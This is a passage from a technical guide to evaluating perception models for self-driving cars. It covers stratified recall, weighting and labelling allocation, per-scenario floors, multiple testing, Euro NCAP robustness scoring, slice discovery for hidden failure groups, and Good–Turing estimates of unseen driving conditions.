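The robotaxi company now has a recall and an interval for every stratum, and somebody has to decide whether the model goes into the cars. Part of that decision is whether to combine the strata into one number again. A pooled score takes its weights from whatever the cars happened to record, but a tester who combines the strata deliberately can choose the weights:

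combined recall = sum over strata of (weight × recall in the stratum)

The weights add up to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the company has only two strata. Daytime driving has 98.4% of the objects and a recall of 0.95, and rainy nights have 1.6% of the objects and a recall of 0.60.

| Method | Weight of rainy nights | Combined recall | What the number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure weights | 1.6% | 94.4% | share of all objects on the road that the model finds |
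| Harm weights, with a miss on a rainy night ten times as harmful | 14% | 90.1% | share of the possible harm that the model avoids |
| Equal weights | 50% | 77.5% | recall in an average scenario on the list |
| Worst stratum alone | 100% | 60.0% | recall where the model is weakest |

An operator who wants to predict how many objects the fleet will miss next year needs exposure weights, because only they give that total. But with these weights, a failure on rainy nights barely changes the total, which is the original problem again. The weights can also go out of date when the company moves to a rainier city or when winter comes.

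Equal weights require no traffic data, and a rare scenario counts as much as a common one. But the result depends on how the company divides up the list of scenarios. If it split rainy nights into light, moderate and heavy rain, with a recall of 60% in each, the equal-weight mean would fall from 77.5% to about 69%, even though the model and the recordings were the same. Equal-weight means are therefore only comparable between models tested on the same list.

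Harm weights multiply each scenario's exposure by the harm one miss does there, so they come closest to what people mean by safety. But the factor of 10 in the table is a guess. With a factor of 3 the combined recall is 93.4%, and with a factor of 30 it is 83.5%. A company could make its model look safer by choosing a low factor, so it should set the factor before the test and report the result for several values.

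The best argument for judging a model only by its worst stratum is that accurate detection at noon does not protect a pedestrian on a rainy night. But this rule ignores the other strata, so a new version that improved in 24 of them and lost a point in the worst one would be rated worse than the old one. The worst stratum may also be one where every available detector does badly, and chance distorts its score the most.

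### Reweighting the 25-scenario study

Gohari and colleagues measured mAP on four routes in six conditions, and their results show how much the weights matter with real detectors. Averaged over the six conditions, YOLOv8's mAP is 34.3 on campus, 24.3 on the highway, 34.5 on residential streets and 43.6 on rural roads. Weighting the routes equally gives an overall mAP of 34.2. Weighting them by their share of the recorded keyframes (37% campus, 31% residential, 22% rural and 10% highway) gives 35.4. For a car that spends 70% of its time on the highway and 10% on each of the other routes, the overall mAP is 28.3.

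The next table repeats the calculation for all three detectors and adds a car that drives only in direct sunlight, rain and snow.

| Weighting | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 34.2 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| Recorded keyframes | 35.4 | 53.6 | 57.0 |
| 70% highway, 10% each for the other routes | 28.3 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Sunlight, rain and snow only, equal weights | 35.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 |
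| Worst scenario alone | 12.9 | 25.6 | 26.8 |

The recorded mix slightly overstates the performance of all three detectors because it contains so little highway driving. SAM3's lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.1 for the highway car and disappears for the car that avoids fog and darkness. With 30 frames per scenario, a one-point gap is too small to justify choosing one detector over another, but YOLOv8's drop from 34.2 to 28.3 would matter to a company that runs a highway service.

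These are means of mAPs, so 35.4 is not the score YOLOv8 would get on all the keyframes pooled together. The calculation also treats the six conditions on each route as equally common, because the keyframes are counted only by route. Recall is the better score to reweight because, unlike AP, it can be averaged across strata exactly.

### Estimating the average from unequal samples

Statisticians call the exposure-weighted average of the strata a stratified estimate. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give its variance for a random sample within each stratum:

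variance = sum over strata of weight² × (s²/n) × (1 − n/N)

Here n is the number of labelled objects in the stratum, N is the total number of objects in it, and s² is the variance of a single result. For hits and misses, s² is approximately r(1 − r), where r is the recall. If the frames are correlated, n should be the effective sample size.

The last factor is the finite-population correction. If a company has 500 recorded objects from rainy nights and labels 400 of them, the factor is 0.2, because 100 of the 500 results are still unknown. The factor is correct for estimating recall on those 500 objects. But the robotaxi company wants to estimate recall on next winter's rainy nights, and it has recorded none of those, so it should leave the factor out.

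Weights also repair a test set in which somebody labelled the strata at different rates. Suppose the company labelled every frame from rainy nights on the highway but only one in 200 from dry afternoons. The model finds 600 of 1,000 objects in the rain and 4,750 of 5,000 on the dry afternoons. Adding these up gives a recall of 5,350/6,000, or 89%, which describes no road anywhere. Each afternoon object stands for 200, so the estimate for the recorded driving is

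(4,750 × 200 + 600) / (5,000 × 200 + 1,000) = 95.0%

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes the general rule, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It divides each result by the probability that the example entered the sample, adds up these values, and divides the total by the known number of examples. The company doesn't know how many objects its unlabelled frames contain, so it has to estimate that number by weighting the sampled objects in the same way.

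The same multipliers can produce a proper pooled AP. The scoring program counts every object and every detection from the afternoons 200 times as it goes through the detections in order of confidence.

### Dividing a labelling budget

The variance formula also shows where labels do the most good. For a fixed number of labels, the variance of the average is smallest when

labels in a stratum ∝ weight × s

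Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. A stratum gets more labels if it is common or if its results vary a lot. In the two-stratum example, s is 0.218 by day and 0.490 on rainy nights, so with 10,000 labels the share for rainy nights is

0.016 × 0.490 / (0.984 × 0.218 + 0.016 × 0.490) = 3.5%

That is about 350 objects, more than twice the 160 that a proportional split would give but far fewer than the 5,000 of an equal split. The table compares these splits and gives 95% margins in percentage points, assuming the objects are independent.

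| Split | Day | Rainy night | Margin of the average | Margin on rainy nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to exposure | 9,840 | 160 | ±0.44 | ±7.6 |
| Neyman allocation | 9,647 | 353 | ±0.44 | ±5.1 |
| Minimum of 1,000 per stratum | 9,000 | 1,000 | ±0.45 | ±3.0 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | ±0.59 | ±1.4 |

The two aims conflict because rainy nights count for only 1.6% of the average, so an error in their recall hardly affects it. Labeling them does little to improve the estimate of the average, but it is needed to judge whether the car is safe on rainy nights. A tester who cares mainly about the difference between day and night should drop the weights and divide the labels in proportion to s alone, which gives rainy nights about 6,900 labels.

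The usual compromise is to set a minimum for each stratum and divide the rest of the budget using the Neyman rule. Here, a minimum of 1,000 labels narrows the margin on rainy nights from 5.1 points to 3.0 and widens the margin of the average by only a hundredth of a point. With 40 strata the minimum has to be lower, because 40 × 1,000 is four times the budget. A minimum of 150 would use 6,000 labels and still give each stratum a margin of about 5 points at a recall of 0.90.

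Morikawa and colleagues note that if a label in a stratum costs c, the best allocation to that stratum is proportional to weight × s / √c. If a rainy-night object cost four times as much as a daytime one, because of the special drives and slower labelling, the same budget would buy about 9,300 daytime objects and 170 rainy-night objects.

However, s depends on the recall, which the company is trying to measure. It could label a small pilot sample first, but if the model finds all of the first ten objects in a stratum, the estimated s is zero and the rule assigns that stratum no more labels. A model with a recall of 0.90 would find all ten 35% of the time. TS-Neyman avoids this problem by choosing examples to label one at a time. It draws a plausible variance for each stratum from a probability distribution that is still wide when there are few labels, then labels an example from the stratum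 where the drawn variance implies the largest improvement.

Morikawa and colleagues tried this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, with strata based on a model's confidence. The mean squared error was about 7–14% lower than with equal allocation. When the pilot was small, rules that relied on its variance estimates could have errors more than ten times as large.

Fogliato and colleagues note that companies typically outsource annotation and have it done all at once, so they can't choose the images to label one at a time. They tested one-off splits of the labeling budget on image classifiers and recommend proportional allocation as reliable, though Neyman allocation is sometimes better. Their strata were groups of images on which they expected the classifier to be about equally accurate. This cut the labels needed for a given precision to about a tenth on CIFAR-10, a set of small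 photographs, but saved none on images from a simulated environment.

Strata based on weather are unlikely to produce savings like that. In the example, drawing 10,000 objects at random without strata would give the average a margin of 0.45 points, compared with 0.44 for the proportional split. The purpose of dividing a test set by scenario is to show how the model performs in each one. A company that also wants to estimate the average from a smaller sample can group the frames within each scenario by the model's confidence.

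### A floor for every stratum

An average can inform the decision, but it shouldn't make it. The safer rule is a floor, a minimum recall that the model must reach in every stratum. The tester should compare the floor with the lower end of the interval, because a measured recall above the floor may be luck. For the Wilson interval described earlier, the lower end clears the floor if

measured recall ≥ floor + 1.96 × √(floor × (1 − floor) / n)

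The table applies this to a floor of 80%.

| Independent objects | The model must find | Chance of passing with a true recall of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 (92%) | 43% |
| 139 | 121 (87%) | about 90% |
| 270 | 229 (85%) | 99.7% |

A good model will often fail in a small stratum, and some developers will call that unfair. But letting models pass wherever data is scarce would reward companies for not collecting it. It is better to allow a third outcome besides pass and fail. The model passes if the whole interval is above the floor and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the floor is inside the interval, the company needs more recordings. Even the 353 objects of the Neyman allocation are enough for a verdict on the rainy nights in the example. The model found 212 of them, so the interval runs from about 55% to 65%, far below the 80% floor.

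The floor should be higher where a miss does more harm, as for pedestrians on the highway, so the harm estimates are still useful for setting it. If the model fails in a stratum, the company can improve the model or remove that scenario from the ODD, for example by keeping its cars off the highway on rainy nights.

A floor should apply to the error rate at the confidence threshold in use. In *meval*, a paper on software for testing models by patient group, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) trained a model on chest X-rays and measured how often it correctly withheld a "no finding" result from patients with a disease. This rate differed significantly between racial groups, but the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of threshold, did not. A floor on the AUROC alone would not have revealed this difference.

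### Comparing two versions on the same frames

Most tests compare a new version of a model with the one already in the cars. Both versions should run on the same frames, because then the objects that both find or both miss cancel out. Here is a possible result for 400 objects on rainy nights:

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 230 | 10 |
| Old version misses it | 34 | 126 |

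On the same 400 objects, the old version's recall is 60% and the new one's is 66%. Only the 44 objects on which the versions disagree help show which is better. The new version detects 34 of these, and the old one detects the other 10. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that detects any of the 44, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.04% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the results came from two separate sets of 400 objects instead, the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points, and a gain of 6 points would not be significant.

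Sutariya and Petersen warn that much of the advice on comparing models assumes such pairs and doesn't carry over to comparing groups. Rainy nights and dry days contain different objects, so their results can't be paired. The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the objects are independent. If one parked van accounts for 20 of the 34 improvements, those 20 aren't independent, and the tester should resample whole scenes, keeping both versions' results together, and look at the spread of the difference.

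The paired comparison allows a second rule for passing: the new version may not lose more than a set amount in any stratum. With a limit of 2 points, for example, the interval for the difference must not extend below −2. This rule would catch a version that does much worse on rainy nights but slightly better everywhere else.

### False alarms among 25 strata

A tester who checks each of 25 independent strata at the 5% level for being worse than the rest has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A stratum is then flagged only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance) is below 0.002. The matching confidence intervals extend 3.09 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

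The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen use in their software, gives the same protection as Bonferroni and detects more. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/25, the next with 0.05/24, then 0.05/23, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.0019, 0.0021 and 0.004, Holm–Bonferroni flags three strata, while Bonferroni flags two because it compares every p-value with 0.05/25, or 0.002.

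Running fewer tests reduces the correction needed. Comparing every stratum with every other would take 300 tests for 25 strata. Sutariya and Petersen compare each group only with its complement, the cases that differ from it in every defining attribute. They would compare rainy nights with dry days, leaving out rainy days and dry nights. They also let the user set a minimum group size. A looser correction such as Benjamini–Hochberg is enough for deciding where to record next, because a few wasted drives do no harm. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged strata.

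When the pass rule sets a floor in every stratum, the usual correction for multiple tests would be a mistake. A model that is below the floor in some stratum can pass only if it gets lucky there, so adding strata doesn't make a wrong approval more likely. It does make a good model more likely to fail. A model with a 90% chance of passing in each of 25 independent strata has only a 7% chance of passing in all of them. If its true recall is 90% everywhere and the floor is 80%, increasing each stratum from 139 independent objects to 270 raises its chance of passing all 25 to about 93%. The remedy is therefore more data, and lowering the floor after seeing the results would defeat its purpose.

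Chance also makes the worst stratum look worse than it is. Gohari and colleagues labelled an average of 127 objects per scenario. If a model had a recall of 0.90 in all 25 scenarios and the objects were independent, each measured recall would have a standard error of 2.7 points. The lowest of 25 such results is on average almost two standard errors below the true value:

0.90 − 1.97 × 0.027 = 0.85

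A company that reported "85% in the worst scenario" would be describing a weakness that doesn't exist. With 1,000 objects per scenario, the lowest result would be near 88%. The same model therefore looks better by this measure when its test set is larger.

To correct for this, the tester can calculate how low the worst result would fall by chance if all strata were equal. In this example it would be below about 0.82 only 5% of the time, so a result of 0.75 would indicate a real weakness. The partial merging described earlier, which moves the results of small strata toward a predicted value, also reduces the bias. The cleanest method is to record new data in the worst stratum and report that result separately, because the chance errors that put it last won't carry over to the new data.

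### How Euro NCAP scores robustness

Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, has had to settle the same questions in public. Since January 2026, its tests have included variations in weather, light and traffic, which it calls robustness layers. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that cars tuned to a few fixed tests could score well and then perform worse after small, realistic changes. In their trials, traffic cones beside the road or a parked car made some cars brake much less effectively.

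Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) divides each test scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing from the near side, into a grid of speeds and impact points. The manufacturer predicts a result for every cell. In the standard range, each cell earns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the score is the unweighted average of the cells multiplied by the points available. An extended range covers harder cases, such as higher speeds.

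The robustness layers come on top. A car earns

layer score = points available × layers claimed / layers applicable

but only if it has at least half of the standard-range points in that scenario. According to Palao and colleagues, roughly 80% of the score comes from the standard range, 10% from the extended range and 10% from the layers. Ten layers apply to the pedestrian crossing from the near side, and one of them covers rain, fog, and dirt, ice or moisture together. If the 80–10–10 division holds within the scenario, bad weather is worth about 1% of its points. A buyer could hardly learn from the score that a car's emergency braking stops working in rain.

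Euro NCAP checks the predictions with three to five random tests per scenario in the standard range, adding one randomly chosen layer that varies the driver's input or the target's movement. If the car does worse than predicted with the layer, it fails that layer for the scenario. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user counts as failed in every scenario with that kind of road user. But if a car fell short in a tenth of the cells, three randomly chosen cells would include none of them about 73% of the time.

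The layers that matter most for perception, such as weather and sun glare, get less scrutiny. The manufacturer submits its own data from real roads, and Euro NCAP can request track tests only for some of these layers' conditions, such as darkness and roadside clutter. Palao and colleagues say that some loss of performance in these layers is acceptable as long as the function remains available.

The star ratings follow a stricter rule. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) has four stages, from safe driving to rescue after a crash, and a car must reach a minimum score in each. Five stars will require 80% in every stage once a transition period ends. In 2026, they require only 60% for safe driving and 70% for crash avoidance. A car that falls short in one stage can use up to 5 points from a neighbouring one. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average of the stages, but uses it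 only to rank the best cars of the year.

A minimum score for a stage doesn't prevent low scores on the parts averaged into it. Autotouring, the magazine of Luxembourg's automobile club, reports that the BMW iX3 got five stars in 2026 with 86% for crash protection. That figure includes 64% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and just 17% for the pelvis. These results are for the car's bodywork, not its sensors, but a perception test with a minimum score for "night" and none for pedestrians at night would have the same problem.

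Euro NCAP tests whole vehicles, so its scores are a poor measure of a detector. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested one camera and one radar separately on a test track. In darkness the camera detected the target car clearly less often and estimated its distance less accurately, while the radar was hardly affected. A car with both sensors might therefore brake in time at night even though its camera model fails. A car may also brake too late even though its sensors detect a pedestrian well.

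## Failures in conditions that nobody listed

Requiring a minimum score in every stratum protects pedestrians only in the conditions the robotaxi company listed. If the detector often misses people under umbrellas but nobody tagged umbrellas, the misses are spread across all the rainy strata, and each of those can still pass.

Umbrellas appear in the test data, so a tester who studies the model's errors may notice them, but other conditions don't appear there at all. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats hidden subgroups and unseen data as separate problems, and a tester needs different methods for each.

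### Hidden groups in X-ray collections

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" to mean that data contains unrecognised groups on which a model may do worse. The researchers looked for such groups in hip X-rays from an Adelaide hospital, in MURA (X-rays of limbs, labelled only as normal or abnormal) and in CXR14 (112,120 chest X-rays). The table gives either sensitivity or AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients.

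| X-rays | Hidden group | Measure | In the group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | subtle fractures | sensitivity | 90.0% | 98.1% |
| Hip fractures | cervical fractures, a less common type | sensitivity | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| MURA | degenerative joint disease | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CXR14 | collapsed lung without a chest drain | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.87 |

A radiologist wrote a fuller list of subclasses for the hip and limb images and labelled the images with them, much as a tester tags frames by scenario. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion. It misses any group the expert didn't think of, and a new treatment can make the list obsolete. The hip data include only 38 subtle fractures, so the interval for the model's sensitivity to them runs from about 76% to 96%. The score for degenerative disease is poor partly because the original labels marked only 60% of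 those images as abnormal.

A radiologist found the chest drain problem by error auditing, which means looking through a model's mistakes for a pattern. Many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed were in patients without a drain. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. AUROC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, and precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The model had probably learned to recognise the drain. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Error auditing depends on somebody spotting the pattern, which is hard when a group is rare and produces few errors.

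The third method was k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar examples into clusters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied it to the numbers that the network computes just before its final answer, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, a difference nobody would have noticed.

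The paper reports performance differences of up to 20%, but precision differs by 30 points between patients with and without drains.

### Slice discovery step by step

A slice is a group of examples that share a recognisable feature and on which the model does badly. Automatic slice discovery extends the clustering method, and a complete version has four steps:

1. Embed the test examples, which means turning each one into a list of numbers with a pretrained network, as in an image search. For a detector, each object or false alarm should be an example of its own, because a whole image may contain one miss and ten correct detections.
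2. Cluster the examples by these numbers and by the model's results.
3. Describe each cluster that has many errors, by looking at it, by comparing its tags with those of the other examples or by having a language model write captions.
4. Collect fresh examples that fit the description, and measure the error rate again.

*Domino* (2022) presents a widely used method for the second step. In a simplified version without labels, the fit of an example to a cluster is

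fit = size of cluster × P(embedding | cluster) × P(model's output | cluster)^γ

A cluster's size is its share of all examples. When γ = 0, the clusters depend only on appearance. A larger γ gives the model's output more weight.

The fourth step is necessary because the worst cluster, like the worst stratum, looks bad partly by chance. Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects in every condition, and a tester sorts 2,000 independent objects into 40 clusters of 50 by appearance. The average cluster has 5 misses, but the worst of the 40 has about 10, a miss rate of 20%. The tester looks at those 50 objects, notices that several are people carrying backpacks, and reports that the detector is weak on backpacks. On new recordings, the detector would miss only about 10% of people carrying backpacks.

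Using the errors to form the clusters increases this bias. In the extreme case, a cluster contains only missed objects, so its miss rate is 100% whatever the objects look like. The tester therefore has to select fresh examples from different drives without knowing whether the model missed them. Testing only the three worst clusters on fresh data also means correcting for three comparisons instead of 40.

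### Discovered subgroups in 223,228 chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on a model that detects enlarged hearts. They fitted a simplified Domino to 22,263 validation images and used the resulting clusters to sort 22,281 separate test images into 15 subgroups. They then compared each subgroup with all the other test images, correcting for the number of comparisons.

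Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 discovered subgroups and ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. In 17 groups based on recorded data, such as age, sex and camera position, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that discovering subgroups exposes larger gaps in accuracy.

That conclusion depends heavily on one subgroup, where accuracy is 0.61, sensitivity is 0.98 and specificity (the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears) is 0.02. The clustering used the model's output, and this subgroup consists almost entirely of images that the model classified as positive. Any such group has a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0, however good the model is. Testing on fresh data removes the luck of selection, but it doesn't fix this problem. About 61% of the positive results in this subgroup are correct, and the study's overall figures imply a precision of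 roughly 58% for the whole test set, so the model is no less reliable here when it reports an enlarged heart. Without this subgroup, accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, a gap hardly wider than the one between the recorded groups.

The team found many pacemakers in the images of the next-worst subgroup, which suggests that the model had associated pacemakers with enlarged hearts. Retraining with extra weight on that subgroup raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could be due to chance.

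To check the method against known answers, the team also added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or both to some X-rays, more often for patients with the disease. The method separated all four combinations (tag, lines, both and neither), though the team had deliberately made the marks strong. On the real X-rays, several subgroups matched nothing in the recorded data, and two with similar descriptions differed by 6 points in accuracy.

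### Clusters based on image frequencies

A network trained to ignore noise and blur may give a noisy image nearly the same embedding as a clean one, which hides the cause of a failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) therefore clusters images without a neural network. It uses a Fourier transform to measure how much of each image is coarse shape and how much is fine detail, then groups images with similar profiles.

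They trained models for three lung conditions on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested them on it and three other collections. To check that the clusters were meaningful, they compared them with random groups of the same sizes and the same mix of sick and healthy patients. AUROC varied more between the frequency clusters than between the random groups, sometimes almost twice as much.

Their most striking result is less reliable. In one collection, the worst slice had an AUROC of 0.645 for fluid around the lungs, while groups by age, sex and camera position ranged from 0.824 to 0.863. But the team picked that slice using the same images they used to measure its AUROC, and the result covers one of nine combinations of disease and unfamiliar collection.

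A group of outliers gives better evidence. The team formed it by merging all clusters of fewer than ten images, a rule that doesn't use the model's errors. AUROC on this group was below the collection's overall value in seven of the nine combinations and above it in two, averaging 0.086 lower. On CheXpert, AUROC was about as high on the outliers as on the other clusters, so a held-out set from the training hospital would not have revealed the problem.

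### CAPRA and missing tags

Sometimes the tester knows which attributes matter but has no record of them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that predicts attributes such as age group or image quality from the image itself. It adjusts these predictions using a small set of images with known attributes, then groups the other images by the resulting probabilities. Li and colleagues tested it on photographs of retinas (BRSET) and skin lesions (HAM10000) and on CheXpert. The table compares the predicted groups with the true ones for the attribute most closely tied to failure.

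| Images | Agreement with the true groups | Performance gap, true groups | Performance gap, predicted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 83.3% | 4.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Skin lesions | 81.7% | 33.4 points | 10.8 points |
| Chest X-rays | 70.5% | 6.3 points | 22.5 points |

The predicted groups resemble the true ones, but the gaps in recall between the predicted groups are far off, too large in two cases and much too small in the third. Random tagging errors would usually shrink a gap, so the two large gaps suggest that the errors aren't random, perhaps because images that are hard to diagnose are also hard to assign to a group. The predicted groups are therefore better for choosing images for an expert to examine than for reporting recall.

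Most of the benefit on retinal images came from knowing the attributes of 2–5% of them, so a robotaxi company could try something similar by hand-tagging a few thousand frames of old footage. But CAPRA only fills in attributes that somebody has already named, so it would not discover the umbrellas.

Li and colleagues also compared two versions of their model on retinal images. The simpler version had higher balanced accuracy on BRSET (81.6% versus 80.2%), while the full version did better on handheld-camera images that neither version had trained on (69.1% versus 66.8%). Both differences are within the reported uncertainty, but they illustrate how a ranking can change with the conditions.

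### Slice discovery on object detectors

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests slice discovery on object detectors. Its benchmark has about 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI (a driving dataset) and a collection of faces. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 kinds of detection failure, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck. Annotators then matched individual errors to these descriptions.

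In the team's own method, a language model first proposes conditions in which a detector might fail. A second model, which accepts images as well as text, scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises. A high error rate alone isn't enough, because it could result from objects the second model assigned to the wrong condition.

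For each known slice, the team counted how many of a method's ten highest-ranked objects belonged to the slice. Their method averaged 73%. *HiBug2* (2025), which searches through combinations of tags, got 63%. An older version of HiBug got 31%. FACTS, which clusters embeddings and counts a whole image as wrong if one box is wrong, got 28%.

These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work on a real test set. Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the known slices with the correct answer, so the methods did not have to separate systematic failures from scattered ones. The verification step also takes the steepest rise in errors over many small ranges of the score, which chance can inflate, and it reuses the search images. The results combine all three sources, so they don't show how well the methods work on driving alone.

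Conditions proposed from general knowledge alone scored 62%, those derived from the images alone scored 21%, and those based on both scored 73%. The images therefore helped, but much of the success came from knowing what tends to be difficult for a detector, and testers already use that knowledge when they list scenarios.

Other work applies slice discovery to road users in case studies. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts examined 13 slices of a car detector's results. They traced one slice to poor labels, and one expert who noticed snow in some images searched for more snowy images to see whether snow hurt detection. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) shows slices of similar-looking pedestrian images from BDD100K, a driving dataset. This similarity makes a slice easier to understand, but a miss rate from new drives would be better evidence that the weakness is real.

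### The chance of a condition not yet seen

Slice discovery can't find a condition that is missing from the data, but the data do give an estimate of how often such conditions will occur. Suppose the robotaxi company has recorded 10,000 independent drives and noted one combination of conditions for each. If 40 combinations appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next drive shows a new combination is

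combinations seen exactly once / number of drives = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It works because it is equivalent to removing each drive in turn and checking whether its combination occurs in the other 9,999. For 40 of the 10,000 drives it doesn't, because their combinations appeared only once. If a fleet makes 1,000 drives a day, about four a day should therefore be in new combinations at first.

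The 0.4% estimate covers all unseen combinations together. By the rule of three, any one combination that never appeared in 10,000 drives probably occurs in fewer than 0.03% of drives. The 0.4% is therefore likely to be spread over a dozen or more combinations, which makes them expensive to record.

*An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that the estimate can vary a lot in small samples. A common approximation for its standard error is

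√(combinations seen once + 2 × combinations seen twice) / number of drives

If 25 combinations appeared twice, this gives √90 / 10,000, or about 0.09 points, so the 95% range is roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

The estimate also rests on several assumptions:

- The drives are independent. If 12 cars go out on the same morning of freezing fog, that combination appears 12 times and doesn't count as a single sighting, so the estimate comes out too low. Counting mornings or storms instead of drives reduces the problem.
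- The next drive comes from the same mix as the recorded ones. The 0.4% says nothing about a new city or the first winter after a summer of recording, and the company has to leave its targeted drives out of the count.
- The tags describe everything that matters. A drive past a new type of electric scooter counts as familiar if no tag records scooters.

How well a dataset covers combinations of conditions depends on how those combinations are defined, as well as on the data. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the idea to conditions that are present but have too few examples. They divided 1,533 short motion-sensor recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 and 78 finer states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. The share of the data in poorly covered states rose each time.

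With even finer states, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions divided by diagnosis code. It is this high partly because the team divided a small sample so finely. The motion recordings also overlap in time and come from only two people, so they are far from independent. A robotaxi company should settle on its tags before counting, because adding a tag could greatly increase the number of combinations seen only once.

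Most new combinations will probably cause no trouble, but the company can apply the same formula to causes of failure. If engineers traced the failures in 10,000 drives and found 15 causes that each occurred once, the chance that the next drive shows a new cause would be about 0.15%.

### Leaving one scenario out of training

A tester can imitate an unseen condition by removing a known one from the training data. For example, the tester trains one model without any rainy nights and another with rainy nights but without an equal number of other frames, so that both training sets are the same size. Both models are then tested on the same held-out rainy nights. If recall is 85% with rainy nights in training and 70% without, leaving them out lowers recall by 15 points. Repeating this for each scenario shows which ones the model can handle without having seen them and which ones need recordings.

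Testing on another dataset is a less controlled way to find such failures. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) compares detectors across four datasets, including Cityscapes and BDD100K. BDD100K is much more varied than Cityscapes and includes night, rain and snow scenes, but the datasets also have different class lists, which the paper treats as a separate source of error. A drop in performance between datasets can therefore come from the camera, the city or the labels as well as the weather. The tests by Halimi and colleagues have the same limitation, since their models were trained on one dataset and tested on three others.

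Good results in these tests don't predict how the model will do in a condition that nobody has thought of. The model has had some preparation for the conditions the team leaves out, but it would have none for an unknown one. When the team leaves out rainy nights, the training data still include rainy days and dry nights, so the model has been trained on both rain and darkness. Leaving out all rain is a harder and more realistic test. Even then, the developers knew about rain when they chose the sensors, the network and the training method, and a pretrained network has probably already been trained on many pictures of rain.

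Good results in the listed rare strata have the same weakness. Somebody listed those scenarios after recognising them as common, dangerous or physically difficult, and the company then collected data and fixed the failures, so they are not a random sample of all scenarios. Even if they were, a model that passed all 25 could still fail in up to 11% of scenarios, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

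### Monitoring on the road

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard aims to make the unknown, hazardous group as small as possible. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low. Anything new that turns up in operation after release goes back into the same process, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023).

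Monitoring can also check the estimate made before release, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) recommends. In the example with two strata, the company expected to miss 5.6% of objects, based on miss rates of 5% by day and 40% on rainy nights. Suppose rainy nights rise to 5% of objects in winter. The expected miss rate is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%

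The company labels 2,000 independent objects drawn at random from winter driving, and the model missed 180 of them, or 9%. The confidence interval runs from 7.8% to 10.3%, so the change in weather doesn't explain all of the increase. Either the model does worse in the known strata than it did in the test, or a condition nobody listed is causing misses. Comparing each stratum's miss rate with its test result shows where to look.

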